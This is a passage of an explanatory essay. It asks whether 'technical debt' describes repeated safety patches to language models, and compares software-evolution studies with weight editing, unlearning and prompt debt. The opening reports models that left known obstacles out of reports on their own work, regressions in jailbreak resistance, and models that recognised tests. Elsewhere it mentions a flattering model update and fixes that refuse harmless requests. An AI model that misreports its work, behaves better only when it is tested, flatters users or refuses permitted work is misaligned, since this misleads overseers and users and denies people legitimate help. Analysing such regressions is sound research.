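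Published tests of the new model show further regressions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. After observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", OpenAI also adjusted which requests the models answer and which they refuse.

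The developer disclosed these regressions, which occurred in the most advanced models of the time. Accumulated damage to the weights could have caused them, but so could new reward signals or training for greater persistence. Comparisons between versions are also becoming less reliable, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could keep the same score while its ordinary behaviour gets worse.

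### What an outsider would need to see

In its account of the sycophancy update, OpenAI describes new post-training and changes to the system prompt. Anthropic says it uses model training, prompting and product design to make Claude less wordy. Neither company mentions ROME-style edits, though they or others may still use them. Laboratory evidence on long series of updates is thinnest for the methods these two companies do describe.

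To detect accumulation, an outsider would need a version history that connects test results to what the developer changed:

| Record for each release | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint from which training started | It gives the number of changes stacked in the weights since the last restart |
| Changes to training data and reward signals | Faults such as the goblin habit can pass through these to a model trained afresh |
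| Dated changes to prompts, default settings and serving software | These caused both declines in Claude's quality |
| Results for each question on a fixed set of tests | An average can hide new mistakes, as in the medical exam |
| Results of the tests for every earlier fix, with refusals of harmless requests | A later change may undo an old fix or preserve it by refusing too much |
| The amount of training that each new fix required | A rising cost for comparable fixes would be technical debt in the strict sense |
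| Continued access to older versions | Researchers could run newly invented tests on them |

Researchers could distinguish the possible causes of a decline if they had these records for several cycles of updating and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Damage in the weights should grow with the number of successive changes and disappear after a restart, while a fault in the data or rewards should persist. If the weights are identical before and after a decline, the cause must be in the prompts, settings or serving software.

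Public records of updates to deployed models are far from complete. Willison (2023), a software developer, suggested during the dispute over GPT-4 that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story". At that time OpenAI offered dated versions of its models but kept each available for only a few months. Developers now publish much more about safety tests at launch, but the tests change. According to the change log for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card (2026), the company corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September because it had configured the test wrongly. On the same day it added GPT-6 Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. Someone who compared a later model's scores on the new tests with GPT-6 Astra's original scores could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. Running the older model on the new test, as OpenAI did here,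 avoids that error but is possible only while the older model is available.

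## How far the technical debt comparison holds

Outsiders have no complete history of changes for any deployed language model, but researchers have obtained histories covering a decade or more for some ordinary programs and used them to test whether repeated changes make software harder to change. The results are more mixed than the popularity of the term "technical debt" suggests. Anyone who applies the term to a model's weights is therefore relying on evidence that is still disputed for software.

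### A loan repaid by rewriting

Cunningham (1992) made the comparison with debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, which describes a program for managing short-term investments. His team had grown the product from a working prototype and rewritten its older parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. The debt lets a team deliver sooner, and a prompt rewrite repays it. Until then, the time programmers spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Cunningham warned that unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

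In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham objects to a common reading of technical debt as writing poor code on purpose and planning to improve it later. By debt he meant the gap between the program and what its makers have since learned about its subject. A team that adds features for years without reorganising the code ends up with a program that reflects no understanding of its subject, and all the team's effort goes into interest. The team can repay the debt only if the code is clean enough for a later programmer to see what the author was thinking.

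The term is now used more broadly. *Managing Technical Debt* points out that teams take on debt in many ways besides releasing first versions, sometimes for good reasons.

Cunningham's own meaning of technical debt, a program falling behind what its developers know, fits a language model's training recipe better than its weights. A developer who investigates why a model flatters users may learn that approval ratings reward agreement. The developer can put that lesson into the training examples, reward signals and tests, but can't record it in the weights in a form a colleague could read.

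### Whether old programs become harder to change

*Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) put maintenance at about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977. This share does not measure technical debt, because maintenance usually includes adapting a program to new needs, but it explains why people wanted to know whether maintenance gets harder.

*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces Lehman's laws to a study he did at IBM in 1969. He based the first laws on a single program, the OS/360 operating system. The law of increasing complexity, in its latest form, holds that a program becomes more complex and harder to develop as people change it, unless they work to prevent this.

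Later studies of open-source software mostly contradict that law. Herraiz and colleagues tabulate nine sets of results, eight of which contradict it at least in part. The exception is a qualitative review of eight selected projects. The Linux kernel's growth accelerated for years, whereas Lehman reasoned that rising complexity should slow a program's growth. A later analysis found that the average complexity of the kernel's functions was falling because developers kept adding small, simple ones. The falling average is therefore weak evidence that the difficult parts became simpler.

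The contradiction is weaker than the count suggests. Most of these studies tracked a program's size, while the law concerns the difficulty of changing it. A project can grow faster because more people join, even if each change takes more work. The law is also hard to refute, since a program whose complexity falls may have had diligent maintainers. The studies do count against the simple prediction that continued change must slow a program's growth.

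In a 1988 thesis on the UNIX operating system, Pirzada found that the commercial versions slowed down as Lehman had predicted, while the research and academic versions did not. He attributed the difference to commercial pressure. Sequential editing of language models has a rough parallel, because editing in the same 10,000 facts can ruin a model or leave it usable, depending on how the editing method handles earlier edits.

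### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone system

The most detailed evidence for decay comes from software for telephone switches. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) analysed more than fifteen years of recorded changes to a system with about 100 million lines of source code. It defines code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result, so a program can work correctly and still have decayed.

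Eick and colleagues examined one subsystem of about 2,500 files, to which programmers had made about 130,000 recorded edits. The chance that a change would touch more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. Wider changes are harder because a programmer has to understand more of the code. In 1988, the subsystem also had two distinct clusters of modules that programmers tended to change together. By 1996 the clusters had merged. Eick and colleagues acknowledge that the subsystem's growth may explain part of both trends.

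They also used each module's history to predict its future faults. The number of past changes was a better predictor than the module's size, and large, recent changes contributed the most. In their best model, a change's contribution shrinks each year by a factor of

$$e^{-0.75} \approx 0.47$$

so a change made a year ago counts for about half as much as one made today. Presumably, programmers find and repair many of the faults that a change introduces. The side effects of an edit to a model's weights do not fade with time in this way.

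The evidence on effort is more limited, because working hours were available for only 54 features. A model that included the number of files touched explained 38% of the variation. Eick and colleagues conclude that code does decay, but that they lack evidence of dramatic, widespread decay. They do not find this surprising in a successful product that could still take new features. The choice of program also restricts the result, since a system that had become impossible to change would not have produced fifteen years of records.

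### Fixes that need fixing

Repairs to software often cause new faults. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues) examined fixes for faults discovered after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency faults, which involve the timing of tasks that run at once. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the programmer had never touched the files before.

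In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe cases in which fixing one regression introduces a second, and fixing the second may introduce a third.

A high failure rate is still not the same as growing debt. Suppose that every incorrect fix needs one further fix, which has the same chance of being incorrect. If a fraction $p$ of fixes fail, 100 faults require

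$$100\,(1 + p + p^2 + \dots) = \frac{100}{1-p}$$

fixes. At the rates that Yin and colleagues found, that is between 117 and 132. The extra work is considerable, but the thousandth fault costs no more to repair than the first. Debt would grow only if $p$ rose with the number of earlier fixes, and an overall failure rate cannot reveal whether it does. The same applies to language models. Finding that safety patches often have side effects would not show that the twentieth patch does more harm than the second.

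### Entangled inputs and correction cascades

Machine learning creates further ways for changes to interfere with one another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) warns that small design shortcuts can have wide effects on data and on a model's behaviour.

One cause is entanglement. A trained model weighs its inputs jointly, so a change to one input changes how much the model should rely on the others. Suppose a model predicts delivery times from distance and traffic reports, and the reports understate delays on long routes. Training compensates by giving distance more weight. If an engineer then corrects the reports, the predictions for long routes become too high, even though the correction was right.

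A correction cascade is a series of repairs in which each repair depends on the faults of the previous one. For example, a team may train a small second model to correct the output of the first, and then a third to correct the second. Improving the first model can then make the final output worse, because the later models still correct errors that it no longer makes.

Sequential weight edits can form a cascade too, as the earlier example with two weights shows. Edit 1 added (1, 0) to the matrix, which disturbed the correct output of 0 for the key (0.6, 0.8). Edit 2 restored that output and left the matrix at (0.64, −0.48). If a developer later decides to withdraw edit 1 and subtracts its change, the matrix becomes

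$$(0.64,\,-0.48) - (1,\,0) = (-0.36,\,-0.48)$$

and the output for (0.6, 0.8) drops to −0.6. That output was correct before anyone edited the matrix, and edit 2 existed only to repair a side effect of edit 1. A developer who keeps a copy of every weight change can subtract any of them exactly, but subtracting one may break those that came after it.

### Debt in prompts and program code

Much of the debt in products built on language models lies outside the weights. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) describes prompt cascades, in which a team keeps adding instructions such as "be polite" or "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit the prompt. It recommends moving some of these rules into ordinary program checks, which always behave the same way. The article is mainly conceptual, with one insurance workflow as an example, and does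 not measure how common such cascades are.

Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, uses "prompt debt" for prompts that have no owner, tests or documentation, and for instructions whose purpose everyone has forgotten. Developers admit some of this debt in code comments. According to Dingler, most of it goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, because a team that has never specified what a prompt should do cannot notice when the prompt stops doing it. This is plausible, but Dingler has not measured how much debt goes unnoticed.

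Dingler also gives an economic reason for the neglect. Running tests on ordinary code costs almost nothing, but every test of a prompt requires paid calls to a model. With 200 test questions, five sampled answers to each, and four model calls per answer, checking one rewording takes 4,000 calls. Trying it by hand on a few examples is nearly free, so teams tend to do that instead.

In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) counted the technical debt that developers admit to in code comments, such as "TODO: fix this properly". They searched 477 public repositories, divided equally among projects based on language models, projects based on older machine learning, and projects that used neither.

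| | Language-model projects | Older machine-learning projects |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% |
| Median time before the first such comment | 492 days | 204 days |

Developers therefore admit debt about equally often in the two kinds of project. However, the totals depend on an automatic classifier. When Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 comments it had flagged in language-model projects, 44% did not concern debt. If that share holds for all the flagged comments in those projects, their true rate is closer to 2.2%. The comparison is sound only if the classifier makes similar mistakes on both kinds of code.

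About 32 of the checked comments admitted kinds of debt that earlier research had not listed, such as workarounds for faults in a model or its supporting software, and dependence on a particular model. The finding most relevant to repeated patching is that developers eventually removed about half of all the comments that admitted debt, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file. Old debt seems to stay, perhaps because later code has come to rely on it.

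### Costs that are not damage to the weights

The word "debt" can cover several problems that a developer of safety patches needs to distinguish. Hydari and colleagues separate debt, which accumulates, from a "stochastic tax", the regular cost of keeping an unpredictable system within bounds. Testing is part of that tax, and it can grow even if the model is undamaged. If each of 50 safety patches adds 100 prompts to the test set, the first patch requires 100 test prompts and the fiftieth 5,000. If patches become steadily more expensive, the cause may therefore be the growing test set rather than damage to the model.

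Developers can also postpone safety work by releasing a model before anyone has built a test for a known risk, or before they have evidence that a safeguard works. "Safety debt" would be a reasonable name for these gaps. For example, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update without launch tests that measured sycophancy. Such a gap makes damage more likely to go unnoticed, but it doesn't measure damage, because a newly trained model can lack many tests and a thoroughly tested one may have been through a hundred harmful edits.

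### Four questions for the comparison

Debt has a few features that can be checked against the evidence from software and from language models.

| | Ordinary software | Weights of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Does each fix leave a cost? | Often. Yin and colleagues found that at least 15% to 24% of fixes were incorrect. | Usually a small one. Single ROME edits to GPT-J lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by four points. |
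| Do later fixes cost more? | Probably in some programs. Eick and colleagues found that changes came to involve more files. | With some methods. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found cascading degradation in repeated unlearning. |
| Is the cost hidden? | Partly. Selvanayagam and colleagues could count only what developers admit. | Often. One model tested by Jung and colleagues kept most of its MMLU score but could barely answer open questions. |
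| Can a developer repay it? | Yes, by rewriting, as Cunningham's team did. | Largely. Joint unlearning preserved far more ability than sequential unlearning. |

The second row matters most, because edits create debt in the strict sense only if they make later edits harder. For weight edits, the findings conflict. Gupta and colleagues found that new ROME edits kept succeeding almost until the model failed, so the model lost editability suddenly. Ma and colleagues found that, with editors that keep running statistics, later edits worked better than earlier ones. Therefore, only some methods of changing weights make later edits harder.

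Experiments on models can isolate the effect of accumulated changes better than studies of programs can. Eick and colleagues could not reliably adjust for the skill of the programmer who made each change, so a change might have been difficult because the code had decayed or because the programmer was inexperienced. Researchers can avoid this problem with models by applying the same new patch to a heavily patched model and an untouched copy, then comparing the results.

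Hidden damage also affects different people in the two cases. Decayed code mainly burdens the programmers who have to change it, and customers may not notice. When experimenters find damage in edited models, it is usually lost ability, which affects users immediately even if the developer's benchmarks miss it. The models that Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile are closer to hidden debt, because they behaved well until the next update.

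### Where weights differ from code

Subtracting a model's released weights from its current ones gives the exact change that all the patches have made, but this is a table of millions or billions of numbers, and reading it does not reveal what the patches do. Comparing two versions of a program gives a list of altered lines that a programmer can read, perhaps with a comment that explains a workaround. Weights contain no comments, so a study of admitted debt like that of Selvanayagam and colleagues would be impossible. A developer who wants a record of why each patch was made has to keep it outside the model.

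Both software and models can be returned to an old version. The telephone company could rebuild earlier releases from its records, and OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o after its failed update. A programmer who abandons a tangled program for an older version must then redesign the lost repairs, which takes skilled work, but a model developer who has kept the examples behind each fix can compute all the fixes again together. For single facts this can take little computation, as it did with batch-equivalent editing.

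Safety fixes take more work to redo because they need a new round of post-training and testing. The restart also has to preserve the good effects of every earlier fix, including any that nobody wrote down. If a patch against one kind of attack happened to block another, and no test covers the second, the restarted model may lose that protection without anyone noticing.

A clean start removes damage from the weights but doesn't fix a faulty training recipe, which is how the goblin habit could pass from one OpenAI model to the next. Technical debt in its usual sense describes this problem well. Like ordinary software, a recipe consists of files that people can read, review and annotate, and a filter or reward signal that someone added in a hurry can stay there long after that person has left.

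### When the comparison helps and when it misleads

The comparison helps developers plan because it draws attention to how much work the next change will take, which a benchmark score does not measure. It also explains why a quick fix can be the right choice. When someone publishes a new attack, a developer can block it that day with a filter or a line in the prompt and retrain the model later. In Cunningham's terms, this is a sensible loan as long as someone removes the quick fix after the retraining.

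Taken literally, the comparison even gives a schedule. Let $R$ be the cost of a restart, and suppose that each patch since the last restart costs $c$ more than the one before. If the developer restarts after every $n$ patches, the average additional cost per patch is

$$\frac{R}{n} + \frac{c\,(n-1)}{2}$$

which is lowest when $n = \sqrt{2R/c}$. With a restart that costs 100 units and patches that each cost half a unit more than the last, the developer should restart after every 20 patches. If $c$ is a hundred times smaller, the answer is 200. If it is zero, there is no debt to repay, and only other reasons, such as lost ability, could justify a restart.

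The comparison can also mislead because damage in the calculation rises smoothly, like interest, which would let a developer monitor it and choose when to address it. ROME's disabling edits gave no such warning, so a developer who expected gradual damage would have been unprepared for them.

Comparing edits to debt can also make damage seem inevitable, even though some editing methods kept models usable through tens of thousands of changes or more, and GRACE and similar methods leave the weights unchanged. The comparison may also lead people to blame the weights when the fault is in a prompt or in the software that runs the model, as it was in both declines in Claude's quality.

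The comparison is therefore well supported for prompts, program code and training recipes, where people make readable changes that later changes depend on. For weights, it is a hypothesis about the size of $c$, which nobody has estimated for safety patches. Even Arif and colleagues, who made a series of three fixes, did not record whether each fix took more effort than the last.
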